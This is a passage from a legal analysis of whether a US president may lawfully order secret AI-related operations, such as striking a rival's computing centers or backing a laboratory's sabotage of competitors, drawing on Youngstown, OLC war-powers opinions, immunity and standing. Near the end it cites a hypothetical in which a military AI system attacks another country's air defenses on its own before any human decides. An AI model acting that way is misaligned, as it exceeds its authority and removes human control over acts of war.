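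The administration openly acknowledged the bombing, the boat strikes and the capture of Maduro, so it could treat them as military operations outside the covert action statute. A future president might still cite them as a practice of telling Congress late or telling only one party. He would have trouble meeting Frankfurter's condition that the practice was "never before questioned," because members of Congress protested each time. Briefing only one party would not satisfy section 3093 either, since both the committees and the Gang of Eight include the minority.

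Open operations also give Congress a chance to respond. Within a week of the strikes on Iran, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required the president to seek authorization for further hostilities there. A government lawyer could fairly cite that vote as some evidence of acquiescence, because the senators knew about the bombing. The Senate could not hold a similar vote on action A unless someone told it that the United States was responsible.

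## Step four: what can the president supply alone?

When no statute authorizes an order and Congress's silence adds no authority, the president can rely only on his independent powers. Counsel must name one before arguing how far it extends, and Article II describes these powers only briefly. It vests "the executive Power" in the president, makes him commander in chief, lets him receive ambassadors and, with the Senate's consent, make treaties, and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Judges and government lawyers have worked out most of the rest from practice.

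### Repelling an attack

Almost nobody disputes that a president may fight back against an attack without Congress's approval. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed changing Congress's power in the draft from "make" war to "declare" war, to leave the president free to repel sudden attacks.

The leading decision, the *Prize Cases* (1863), came out of the Civil War. After Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, while Congress was out of session, Abraham Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports. The Navy captured ships that tried to run it, and their owners went to court. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president cannot start a war, but when someone else starts one, the president is bound to "resist force by force" without waiting for Congress. Grier also left it to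 the president to judge whether the fighting had grown large enough to treat as a war. The four dissenters thought only Congress could decide whether to treat it as one.

If a foreign state were already using an AI system to shut down American power grids, the president could order the military to stop it, including by destroying the computers behind the attack. The state in action A has attacked nobody, so the president's lawyers would have to argue that he may also strike before an attack. Most lawyers accept this when an attack is imminent, and Trump's first administration suggested that the usual limits on force don't apply at all to defensive measures to protect Americans. *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson, 2026) notes that the scope of this exception remains unclear. But Fort Sumter had already been attacked when Lincoln responded, while the model in action A may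 be ready next year and its owners may never use it for an attack.

### Commanding the forces

*Fleming v. Page* (1850) concerned import duties on goods from Tampico, a Mexican port that American troops had occupied. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the president may direct the forces "placed by law at his command" and use them to subdue the enemy, but that his conquests do not enlarge the United States. Government lawyers often quote the first half of that passage, but it also helps their opponents, because Congress had raised those forces by law and had declared war on Mexico.

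A president can therefore decide where the military keeps its AI systems, who operates them and how ready they are for use. But he cannot treat a private laboratory's model as part of the armed forces, because no law has made it so. The executive branch uses a separate test to decide whether he may send the forces into a fight that Congress has not authorized.

### Foreign affairs

The broadest language about presidential power comes from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had allowed Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had delegated too much power. Justice George Sutherland rejected that argument, then described the president as the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations, with a power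 that did not depend on any act of Congress.

Roosevelt had acted under a statute, so Sutherland did not need to describe what a president could do without one. Jackson pointed this out in a footnote in *Youngstown*. He wrote that Sutherland had "intimated" in 1936 that a president might act abroad without Congress's authority, but not that he might act contrary to a statute. In *Zivotofsky* in 2015, the government asked the Court to adopt Sutherland's description, and the Court declined because the description had not been necessary to the 1936 result.

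The president's remaining powers are substantial. The president speaks for the country, recognizes governments, negotiates with them, and makes some agreements without the Senate. He could warn a rival to stop a training run, offer a bargain, or expel its diplomats. These are all ways of dealing with another government, and none involves destroying its machines.

### Gathering intelligence

Presidents have employed spies since George Washington. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man whom Lincoln had hired to spy on the Confederacy sued for his unpaid wages. The Court dismissed the suit because the contract had to stay secret, but it had no doubt that Lincoln, as commander in chief, could hire him in wartime.

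This power helps most with action D, the permanent monitoring of large computing facilities. The foreign part looks like traditional espionage on a new scale, but the power is much weaker at home. In 1972 the Court required warrants for wiretaps in domestic security cases and left open what the president may do about foreign powers and their agents. In 2002 a special appeals court for surveillance cases assumed that the president has some power to search for foreign intelligence without a warrant, and said that Congress could not "encroach" on it. A government lawyer would quote that remark, but it did not decide the case. A system that reads the data of every customer in every large American facility also goes far beyond watching foreign agents.

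The authority to collect intelligence also covers only collection. For example, permission to copy the plans of a foreign computing center does not by itself authorize an official to burn out its power supply.

### What only Congress can provide

The president cannot tax, as the government conceded for peacetime tariffs in *Learning Resources*. He also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the Constitution limits any appropriation for the army to two years. An operation that lasts one night may run entirely on equipment the military already owns. But Action D needs money every year, so each new Congress gets a chance to stop it, provided its members know what the money is for.

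The president also cannot make law for people in the United States. In action B, his order can bind the officials to silence, but the owners of the computing centers could legally talk unless a statute, court order or signed agreement required them to keep quiet.

He also has no general power to take property. Truman's lawyers cited cases that gave military commanders wide powers in a theater of war. Black answered that even if "theater of war" is "an expanding concept," it does not cover seizing mills at home to prevent a strike. Lawyers defending action B would argue that the theater extends to wherever the computers are, because the contest over AI takes place there. They might cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952), in which the Court refused compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the Army had blown up as Japanese troops closed in. But that demolition took place in a war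 Congress had declared, when the enemy was hours away.

Offering to pay would not solve the problem. The government told the Court in 1952 that the steel companies could sue for compensation later, and Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property officials had taken unlawfully. The less authority the president had, the harder it might be for the owners in action B to collect from the Treasury.

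### OLC's two-part test

None of the powers above clearly covers a surprise strike on a country that has not attacked. The executive branch claims that the president may order some such strikes anyway, and OLC has reduced the claim to two questions.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), signed by Caroline Krass, clearly sets out two questions. The first is whether the operation serves a sufficiently important national interest. The second, which arises because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, is whether the operation's expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a "war" in the constitutional sense. Krass wrote that only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" will generally qualify, typically ones that expose American troops to significant risk over a substantial period.

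OLC derives this mostly from history. Engel's 2018 Syria opinion cites scholars who, by the middle of the twentieth century, had counted well over 100 deployments without Congress's approval. It also cites more than 80 reports of hostilities since 1973 in which presidents did not rely on a statute. The lists mix very different events, from naval landings to the Korean War, so the totals are weaker evidence than they seem. Presidents also carried out most of the recent operations in public, so they are weak precedents for a secret strike.

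Krass also quoted Robert Jackson, who wrote as attorney general in 1941 that a president may send forces abroad to protect American lives, property or "American interests." But as a justice in *Youngstown*, Jackson wrote that a judge cannot accept an advocate's self-serving claims as authority on a constitutional question, "even if the advocate was himself."

In the Libya opinion, Krass described the power as one that exists "at least insofar as Congress has not specifically restricted it." OLC's test is therefore a test for category two. A lawyer who has found a prohibition in step two cannot use the test to get around it.

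### Libya, Syria, Venezuela and Iran

Krass identified two national interests in Libya, regional stability and the credibility of the United Nations Security Council, which had authorized force to protect civilians. She concluded that the operation would not be a war because President Obama planned a limited mission of air strikes, without ground troops, that he would soon hand to allies. By late June, Senator Richard Lugar was contrasting that forecast with three months of American involvement (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, 2011). Counsel applies the test to what planners expect, and the opinion remains in place even if the forecast proves wrong.

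The Syrian case is closer to an AI strike because the operation was short. In April 2018 the United States fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They landed within a few minutes of each other, and the whole operation took several hours. Steven Engel approved it in the Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), citing regional stability, the humanitarian crisis and the need to deter chemical weapons. He knew of no earlier president who had relied on deterring chemical weapons as a justification under domestic law, but he thought it similar enough to the other interests. He also wrote that judging the worth of an interest is more a question of policy than of law.

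Engel also asked whether the first strike might lead to a wider conflict with Syria, Russia or Iran, and he reviewed materials supporting the advice that it would not. The planners had warned Russia in order to keep aircraft apart, avoided Russian troops and timed the strike for four in the morning to spare civilians, and they did not aim to change the regime. In *The New OLC Opinion on Syria Brings Obama Legal Rationales*, Goldsmith (2018) called Engel's view of presidential power extraordinarily broad but thought it followed straightforwardly from opinions written under Obama.

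The first part of the test has since become very easy to pass. Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela* reports that Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith consider the national interest very broad in modern practice. Marty Lederman would confine it to significant interests that presidents have relied on before, but a president could usually find one of those too.

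Anderson thought OLC's conventional views could accommodate a limited strike, such as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, more easily than a campaign to change the regime. Goldsmith, who once ran OLC, wrote in Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* that he did not know the answer, because the law of war powers is "inscrutable."

The operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 was hard to justify under the second part of the test. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had drafted an opinion on the operation in December, and the Justice Department released a heavily redacted version ten days after the raid, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026). The plan combined ground troops with a preliminary bombardment. Earlier opinions had approved ground troops in Haiti partly because no bombardment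 came first, and bombing in Libya partly because no invasion would follow.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* reports that Gaiser expected significant resistance, including as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites on the approach. He still thought that losing the entire strike force would be unlikely to amount to the casualties of a war in the constitutional sense, and he compared it with the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam. He accepted that regime change was "inevitable." He called the danger of a wider conflict the hardest part of the analysis, and on that point he relied on assurances that officials had no contingency plan for heavy losses or civil unrest.

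The essay rightly argues that this rewards officials for failing to plan. Engel had treated careful planning as evidence that a strike would stay limited, and the absence of a plan shows only that nobody has decided what to do if the strike goes wrong. Gaiser was also hesitant about his own conclusion. According to the essay, he wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the operation fell short of war, leaving that judgment to the president.

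On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign against Iran. It killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Trump called it "massive and ongoing." His March 2 report to Congress cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and chief executive. Anderson thinks the campaign pushes even the executive branch's generous views to their limits. He predicted that executive branch lawyers would defend it as they had the Venezuelan raid, by focusing on the danger to American troops and giving little weight to everything else.

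In April the State Department also argued that the campaign was "only the latest round" of an existing armed conflict, in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026) reports that this came days before a May 1 deadline to obtain Congress's approval or end the war. A lawyer could easily adapt the argument to action A. Large states routinely break into each other's networks, so the lawyer could call the destruction of a rival's computing centers another round in a long online conflict. But if every new attack continues an old conflict, a president never starts a war, and Congress's power to declare one never applies.

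### A strike that lasts one night

Suppose action A goes perfectly. It begins at midnight and ends by morning, no American is in danger, and the rival state permanently loses its ability to compete in advanced AI.

The president could easily name an important interest, such as preventing a hostile state from gaining weapons that the United States could not defend against. Staying ahead of a rival forever is not on Engel's list of accepted interests, but the list is not exhaustive, and OLC only asks whether the president could reasonably think an interest important.

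The nature and duration of the operation also favor him, because it involves no ground troops and is over in hours. His lawyers would compare it with the Syrian strike, which was also brief. The Pentagon wanted that strike to degrade Syria's chemical weapons program for the long term, but OLC did not count the lasting damage as part of the operation's duration. The lawyers would argue that duration means how long the fighting lasts, and that nobody could apply a test that depended on how long the consequences last.

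The scope of Action A weighs against the president's authority to order it alone. Engel described the Syrian mission as "sharply circumscribed", with three sites, one kind of weapon and no attempt to change the regime. Action A also has a list of targets, but its purpose is to end another major power's chance of remaining an equal. States have fought long wars over smaller aims. The president's lawyers could say that "scope" refers to the number of forces and targets, and that political effects do not matter. That answer is hard to reconcile with Engel's method, because he also considered the risk of escalation and the aim of changing a regime.

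In most earlier conflicts, a state that wanted to break a major rival had to fight for months or years, so a lawyer could infer something about an operation's scope and stakes from its expected duration. If AI could achieve the same result in one night, a short duration would no longer show that the stakes are small.

The speed of action A also changes what Congress can do. A long campaign is dangerous, but Congress can cut off the money or vote to end it. Krass, quoting a 1995 opinion on Bosnia, explained that ground troops arguably create a greater need for prior approval because they are hard to withdraw, and Congress might find its power to declare war "effectively foreclosed." A permanent strike forecloses that power more completely than sending 20,000 soldiers to Bosnia could, because the soldiers could eventually be withdrawn. On this reasoning, the speed of action A is a reason to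 ask Congress first.

The remaining factor is the risk of escalation. The president's lawyers would argue that secrecy reduces this risk, because a government that blames faulty software has nobody to retaliate against. Their argument depends on the operation staying secret for as long as the damage lasts. The target state would spend years investigating, and it may have nuclear weapons that the strike left intact. In its 1994 opinion on Haiti, OLC also considered whether American forces would "suffer or inflict" substantial casualties, so deaths in the target state should count too, for example if its hospitals depended on the same computing centers.

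Under the test as Krass and Engel applied it, action A probably needs Congress's approval in advance. Under the version in the Venezuela opinion, where the danger to American troops matters most, OLC might well approve it. The newer version would let a president permanently reorder the world without Congress as long as he risked no American troops, which is a good reason to distrust it.

Goldsmith has called OLC's opinions on force "famously promiscuously permissive," and Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* adds that courts have never helped set limits on the use of force. International law will not limit the president within the executive branch either. Anderson reports that the administration follows an older opinion that the United Nations Charter does not constrain the president's domestic authority to use force. Legal advice on action A would therefore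 depend heavily on which of its precedents OLC chose to follow.

### The nuclear comparison

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense and the generals may advise him, but none of them can veto the order. Cold War planners wanted a president to be able to answer incoming missiles within minutes, and waiting for a second signature might have taken too long.

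The president's ability to launch a nuclear war by himself does not by itself establish a legal right to do so, though people sometimes infer from it that he can surely order something less destructive. Officers use the launch procedure to verify that an order came from the president, not to determine whether the Constitution allows a first strike on a country that has not attacked. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers would have to refuse an illegal order, although he was unsure what would happen next.

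The *Prize Cases* give the president authority to respond to incoming missiles. They do not support an unprovoked nuclear first strike, and it is hard to see how such a strike could be anything but a war. Yet it might last half an hour and put no American soldier in the target country, so a test that counted only duration and immediate danger to troops would absurdly classify it as a minor operation. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons. Congress has not passed their bills, but the constitutional question is the same without them.

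The comparison with a nuclear first strike is limited because an AI strike might kill nobody. But in both cases, a single order could settle a contest between major powers before Congress had met. The president's case for acting alone is weaker with AI in one respect. Congress has known about nuclear weapons since 1945, has funded them every year and has heard presidents openly reserve the option of using them first. It has made no comparable choice about a secret system for disabling a rival's AI.

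The same distinction matters inside a laboratory or a military command. Whoever holds the credentials that start the system controls it, but counsel still has to ask where the right to use it comes from.

### If extinction is near

A president might accept all of this but argue that it can't matter when his advisers say a rival is weeks away from a system that could kill everyone. Congress would argue for months, he might say, and the Constitution is no use if everyone is dead. Jackson himself, dissenting in a 1949 free speech case, warned his colleagues against turning the Bill of Rights into "a suicide pact."

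The best judicial support for this argument is Chief Justice Vinson's dissent in *Youngstown*, which two other justices joined. Vinson thought the majority had forgotten that these were "extraordinary times." Congress had ordered a huge rearmament program, and a steel strike would have wrecked it. He argued that earlier presidents had acted in emergencies without waiting for a statute, and that the duty to execute the laws includes keeping Congress's programs going until Congress can decide what to do. He mocked the alternative as a "messenger-boy" theory of the presidency.

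But the emergency power Vinson described was modest. He stressed that Truman had reported the seizure to Congress at once, had promised to accept its decision and had taken the mills only temporarily, to keep things in place while Congress decided. A president who orders action A tells Congress nothing and leaves it nothing to decide, so neither the majority's reasoning nor the dissenters' supports him. The closest AI equivalent of what Vinson defended would be an announced pause of a few days at a computing center, with the machines left intact.

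Jackson used history to answer the dissenters. The framers knew about emergencies, he wrote, but the only express emergency power they granted was to suspend habeas corpus during a rebellion or invasion. He thought they suspected that emergency powers would tend to produce emergencies. He noted that Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend individual rights without the legislature's agreement. German governments of every political kind used that power, more than 250 times in 13 years, before Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain had fought both world wars with emergency powers that Parliament granted and could take back. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

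A defender of the president can fairly answer that Weimar's politicians were as much to blame for its fall as one clause in its constitution, and that no earlier emergency threatened everyone alive. Few people would want the president to wait if the danger were certain and the remedy sure to work. But the argument depends on both conditions, and a president can rarely be sure of either. Specialists disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and the president's advisers may include people whose project benefits when a rival's fails. Disabling one country's data centers also wouldn't stop someone else from building a dangerous system.

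Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and in 2001 both houses voted to authorize force three days after the September 11 attacks. An operation like action A would take months to prepare, so a president would have time to ask Congress for permission, which weakens the claim that Congress is too slow.

The president could even ask Congress for authority in secret. In January 1811 both houses met behind closed doors and passed an act that allowed President Madison to occupy parts of Spanish Florida under certain conditions. Congress did not publish it until 1818. Leaks are a greater risk now that Congress has 535 members, and a hidden statute would create other problems, but it would still be an act of Congress and would put the order in category one. A president who never asks usually has a reason besides lack of time, possibly that he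 expects Congress to refuse.

### Lincoln's model

Defenders of necessity nearly always cite Lincoln. In the spring of 1861, he ordered a blockade, called for 42,000 volunteers to serve for three years, and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise both. He suspended habeas corpus along the railway line between Philadelphia and Washington. He also had the Treasury advance $2 million, without an appropriation, to three private citizens in New York to buy supplies.

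Lincoln told Congress most of this when it met on July 4. He wrote that he had taken the military measures, "whether strictly legal or not," because the public demanded them and the danger required them. He trusted Congress to ratify them, and believed he had done nothing that it could not have authorized. In August, Congress approved his orders on the army, navy and militia as if it had authorized them in advance. Grier cited that act in the *Prize Cases* as further legal support for the blockade, in case the president's own power was not enough.

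Lincoln's example supports a president who acts first and explains soon afterward. He announced the blockade and the call for troops in public proclamations. He gave Congress his account within three months, and Congress could have refused to fund the war. He was less open about the $2 million, and that delay isn't what people admire in his conduct. He explained the money to Congress only in May 1862, after the House had censured his former secretary of war over army contracts.

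Oren Gross, a law professor, developed a general theory of this kind of conduct in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He worried that when judges stretch the law to fit a crisis, the stretched version survives and applies in ordinary times. Under his proposal, the law stays as it is, and an official who sincerely believes that only an illegal act can save the country may commit it, but must openly admit what he did and that it was illegal. The public can then punish him, make him pay damages, or excuse him through a jury, an election, an indemnity act or a pardon. Because he cannot know what the public will decide, he should act only when he considers the danger worth the personal risk.

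Critics reply that a frightened public will forgive almost anything, especially if other people suffered the harm, and that officials who expect forgiveness will break the law more often. Both objections apply strongly to an attack on a foreign country, whose citizens have no vote in the matter. But even if Gross is right, his theory does not help a president who intends to hide the American role permanently, because the confession separates his model from ordinary lawbreaking, and action A omits it by design. Gross's model also would not make the order lawful, and counsel who relies on it should tell the president so.

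### What Congress can still ratify

In private law, a person who approves an agent's unauthorized act is generally bound only if he knew the important facts. Congress has sometimes approved presidential acts with less knowledge than that. In 1801 Thomas Jefferson sent warships against Tripoli, and an American ship attacked a Tripolitan one by surprise. According to Engel's opinion, Jefferson left out the offensive character of the attack when he asked Congress for authority to go "beyond the line of defense." Congress granted that authority in 1802.

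After sending troops into land that both the United States and Mexico claimed, James Polk told Congress in 1846 that Mexico had shed American blood on American soil. Congress declared war within days, and the Supreme Court later said in the *Prize Cases* that the declaration had ratified his response. But in January 1848 the House voted that Polk had begun the war unconstitutionally, with Lincoln, then a new congressman, in the majority.

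Presidents can shape the account this much even when everyone knows there has been a battle, and they have far more control when nobody knows there has been an attack. Suppose Congress votes extra money for AI defense the year after action A, because a rival's centers have mysteriously failed. Congress would be approving a story that the government made up, though a government lawyer might later call the vote approval of the action itself. A president who briefed Congress years later, with the evidence still in his own files, would be asking it to do what it did for Polk.

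Even after full disclosure, refusing to ratify action A would not undo it, as step three noted. Congress could compensate the victim, punish the officials or impeach the president, but its members would be voting after the strike, facing a rival that might want revenge and a president who controlled the most powerful system left. Many would approve the strike only because disowning it had become too dangerous.

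The other test actions leave Congress with more choice. Congress could order officials to reconnect the machines in action B, though the owners would have lost time and perhaps customers. It could end action D by refusing to fund it the next year. If it instead voted to keep funding the monitoring after honest disclosure to all its members, that vote would count as approval from then on. Action C is harder to undo, since the favored laboratory's rivals may be out of business by the time Congress learns about the president's memorandum.

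## Step five: who may rely on the order, and who could stop it?

Steps one to four test the president's authority. Step five concerns the people who receive his order, such as a military operator or a laboratory's chief executive. They may be held responsible for carrying it out, so they need to know whether the order will protect them if a court later finds that the president had no power to give it. They may also be the last people able to stop the operation, since judges rarely hear of a secret order in time.

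### Captain Little's damages

In the late 1790s, during an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress banned American trade with French territory and let the president order the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The secretary of the navy sent his captains a copy of the act, with a letter telling them to catch ships bound "to or from" those ports. In December 1799 Captain George Little seized the Flying Fish on its way from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish, and because it was leaving a French port, the act would not have allowed Little to seize it even if it had been American.

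The letter made practical sense, because ships could easily evade a law that covered only one direction. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first wanted to excuse Captain Little, because he thought that armies and navies depend on obedience and that the owners could take their claim to the government. His colleagues changed his mind, and he held that the instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass." Marshall left in place an award of $8,504 against Little, and Congress reimbursed him three years later.

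An officer today is better protected from personal liability than Little was. Since 1988, federal law has generally made the United States the defendant when someone sues a federal employee over a wrong committed on the job, and the government can then invoke exceptions, including one for claims that arise abroad. That protection does not cover every suit, and, as Picard worried in step two, it might not cover private claims under the hacking law. Under Marshall's principle, which still holds, a president's order cannot give the person who obeys it any authority the president lacks.

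### How OLC used the public authority defense

The public authority defense is a claim that an otherwise criminal act is lawful because the person had proper government authority for it. It explains why a soldier who kills an enemy in battle is not a murderer.

OLC relied on it in 2010, when the government was considering killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom officials regarded as a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. A federal statute makes it a crime for one American to kill another abroad. OLC's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010) explains why that statute would not apply. David Barron, who wrote it, was then OLC's acting head and had co-written the article on the commander in chief discussed in step two.

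Barron first noted that the statute borrows its definition of murder from older laws that cover only "unlawful" killing, and that courts had long treated a killing under public authority as lawful. He then turned to Congress's purpose in passing the statute in 1994. An American teacher had been murdered in South Korea, and the colleague accused of the crime had gone home, but American prosecutors had no jurisdiction over the killing. Congress was closing that gap, and Barron found no sign that it was thinking about soldiers. He concluded that a military strike would be the "lawful conduct of war," partly because Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda in 2001, and he quoted Jackson's description of category one in support. An American drone strike killed al-Awlaki in September 2011.

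Lawyers defending action A, the military's secret strike on a foreign state's computing centers, could copy most of this argument. They would argue that Congress aimed the hacking law at criminals and spies, not military operators. But they could not copy the last part, because Congress has not authorized force against the state in action A. Barron did not claim that such an authorization was necessary, so the lawyers could try to rely on the president's independent powers instead, but that would return them to the doubtful arguments of step four. Barron also warned that Congress may write some criminal laws specifically to limit what the executive can authorize. The defense therefore protects the operators in action A only if the president had the authority to order the strike.

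### A laboratory holding a presidential memorandum

In a footnote, Barron set aside cases in which a private defendant claims that an official gave him permission. Those cases come to court much more often, and they matter most to the laboratory in action C, which holds a secret presidential memorandum when it attacks its rivals.

In the best-known case, from the Watergate era, a White House official recruited several men to break into a psychiatrist's office and look for information about the man who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), an appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have let two of the burglars argue that they had relied on the official, but the appeals judges disagreed about what such a defense requires. According to *The President Told Me To* (Emmerich, 2025), one judge thought the official must have had actual authority to approve the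 crime, while another would have accepted a belief in his apparent authority.

Most courts have since required actual authority, according to *Public Authority Defense*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors. A federal court in Virginia quoted the same rule in *United States v. Fulcher* (2002), where the defendant said an official had engaged him in covert work. Under this rule, it does not help the laboratory's executives that they sincerely believed the order was lawful. The president must have had the legal power to approve an attack on their competitors' computers, and step two found no basis for that power.

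Emmerich tested the rule on people who stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and who said that Trump had told them to. The trial court rejected their argument because Trump had never clearly authorized the break-in. Emmerich thinks the better reason is that no president has the power to authorize one. Her reason matters more for action C, because a signed memorandum gives the laboratory the clear permission that the rioters lacked.

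The laboratory might do better in California. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed to accept apparent authority in *United States v. Bear*, a 2006 case listed by the law firm Holland & Knight. Much of the American AI industry is in that court's territory, and few officials appear to have more authority than a president. However, the defendant in *Bear* said she had been helping the police investigate drug dealers, and the police do use informants in that way, whereas no official makes a practice of approving one company's sabotage of another.

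The executives could also raise the related defense of entrapment by estoppel, which protects someone whom an official has misinformed about the law. This defense would be strongest if the memorandum expressly declared the operation legal. The Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment by Estoppel Defense* requires that a person "sincerely desirous of obeying the law" would have believed the official and seen no reason to inquire further. One man met that test after a licensed gun dealer assured him that his purchase was legal. A laboratory has many more reasons to inquire further, because it has its own lawyers and must hide the memorandum from everyone it is about to harm.

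In the variant of action C, the president knows about the plan and does nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice guide rejects any defense based on the government's mere knowledge, calling such a defense "a haven for the paranoid felon." It accepts that an official might confer authority by "a wink and a nod," but the defendant must identify the official and connect the gesture to the specific crime. An executive who remembers only that the president nodded and changed the subject would struggle to show that connection.

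Company lawyers may find more comfort in what happened to the telephone companies that helped with President George W. Bush's secret surveillance program after September 11. They did so after receiving letters assuring them that the president had authorized the program. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2008, before the courts had decided whether the letters were a good defense, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity. A company that trusts a president may therefore escape liability, but these companies needed an act of Congress to be sure of it. They were also helping the government with its own program, whereas the laboratory in action C is eliminating its competitors.

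Secrecy could help the laboratory in a different way. A defendant must give prosecutors advance notice of a public authority defense, and a trial with classified evidence requires security clearances, special storage and many closed hearings. The government might drop the charges rather than let a jury see the memorandum. The executives would then go free without any court having found that they acted lawfully.

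### Immunity and pardons

In February 2025 Trump wrote on social media, "He who saves his Country does not violate any Law." A president who believed that a decisive AI action would save the world might find this idea attractive, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court held that prosecutors cannot charge former presidents for certain acts, while assuming that some of those acts might be crimes.

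The Court held that a former president has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts. To overcome the presumption, a prosecutor must show that the case would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch. A former president has no immunity for unofficial acts. The Court did not decide how to classify a secret military order like action A, but the order would almost certainly be official, so a prosecutor would face at least the presumption. The president's memorandum in action C is less clearly official, because he would be helping one private company harm others. His lawyers would still say that he was protecting national security.

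*Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* argues that Chief Justice Roberts reached this result by reversing the meaning of Jackson's opinion. Roberts cited it to support the claim that the president has an exclusive power to remove executive officials, but in the cited passage Jackson wrote only that Roosevelt's administration continued to assert such a power. Roberts also treated the president's ability to speak to the whole country as a reason to protect presidential speech from prosecution. Jackson thought this ability made the president more dangerous, because his influence on public opinion can overwhelm the people who are supposed to check him.

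Some lawyers read the ruling as barring courts from reviewing nearly all presidential orders about carrying out the law. The essay argues that this reading would overrule *Youngstown*. *Learning Resources* supports that argument, since Roberts himself wrote that decision against Trump's tariffs. A judge could still block action B, the secret shutdown of private American computing centers, even if nobody could ever prosecute the president for ordering it.

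Earlier presidents did not expect this protection. The essay retells a story from Jackson's memoir about Roosevelt, who wanted to divert money to build a proper airport for Washington. Roosevelt asked whether he was likely to go to jail for it, and Jackson, then his Solicitor General, offered to go with him.

The immunity also belongs to the president alone. Emmerich points out that the Court based it on the president's unique position, and that presidential aides do not share his absolute immunity from civil suits. They are therefore unlikely to share this immunity either, and the official who starts the AI system could face charges for an act for which the president is immune.

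The president can close part of that gap with a pardon. He can grant one before any charge, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974, but lawyers generally agree that he cannot pardon a crime that nobody has yet committed. That power would let him exempt anyone he liked from any federal law. A memorandum written before the attack could therefore only promise a pardon, and the laboratory would have to trust that he would still be in office, and still willing to grant it, afterward.

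A pardon also covers only federal offenses. In action C, the laboratory's rivals could still sue for their losses, and a state could prosecute under its own computer crime law. Federal officers can sometimes defeat a state prosecution by showing that federal law authorized what they did, but a company relying on an invalid memorandum could not easily do so. The foreign owners' governments could also bring charges, and the executives might have to avoid traveling to any country that would extradite them.

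### Fifty-five days, a year and one night

The punishments described so far come after the operation. To stop it, a court would have to act before it happens, which is unlikely because litigation is slow.

The steel companies had their final ruling 55 days after Truman's order. The tariff cases took much longer. The Congressional Research Service dates the first tariffs to February 1, 2025, and the worldwide ones to April 2. Lower courts ruled against both sets of tariffs but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided the matter on February 20, 2026, 384 days after the first announcement. The courts could still provide a useful remedy in both disputes, because officials can return a steel mill and refund a tax.

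Action A is over in one night. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein imagines a faster case, in which a foreign AI system probes the American power grid at 3:47 a.m. An American military system responds by itself and disables the other country's air defenses within three minutes. The president finds out at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from the news. If nobody gave an order, there is no presidential decision to place in Jackson's categories, and lawyers have to ask instead who allowed the machine to decide.

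A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so the months of preparation before a strike like action A would still leave time for one. But it would be hard to find someone who knows about the plan and has the right to sue. Al-Awlaki's father sued in 2010, after newspapers reported that the government had put his son on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, holding that the father had no right to sue on behalf of an adult son and that the choice of targets was a political question. The government killed al-Awlaki in a strike less than ten months later.

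### Who has standing to sue

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The owners in action B would have standing as soon as officials disconnected their machines, but they could sue only by defying the instruction to say nothing.

Action D, the permanent monitoring of large computing facilities, raises the problem of standing that the Supreme Court considered in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke with people abroad whom the government was likely to watch. The Court ruled five to four that they had no standing because they could not show that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending," and the money they had spent on precautions did not count as an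 injury. The majority also rejected the argument that it should find standing because, if these plaintiffs could not sue, perhaps nobody could.

A few months later, Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, including an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could prove that the government had collected its data. In 2015 an appeals court found that the program went beyond what its statute allowed. The customers of the facilities in action D would probably need a similar leak.

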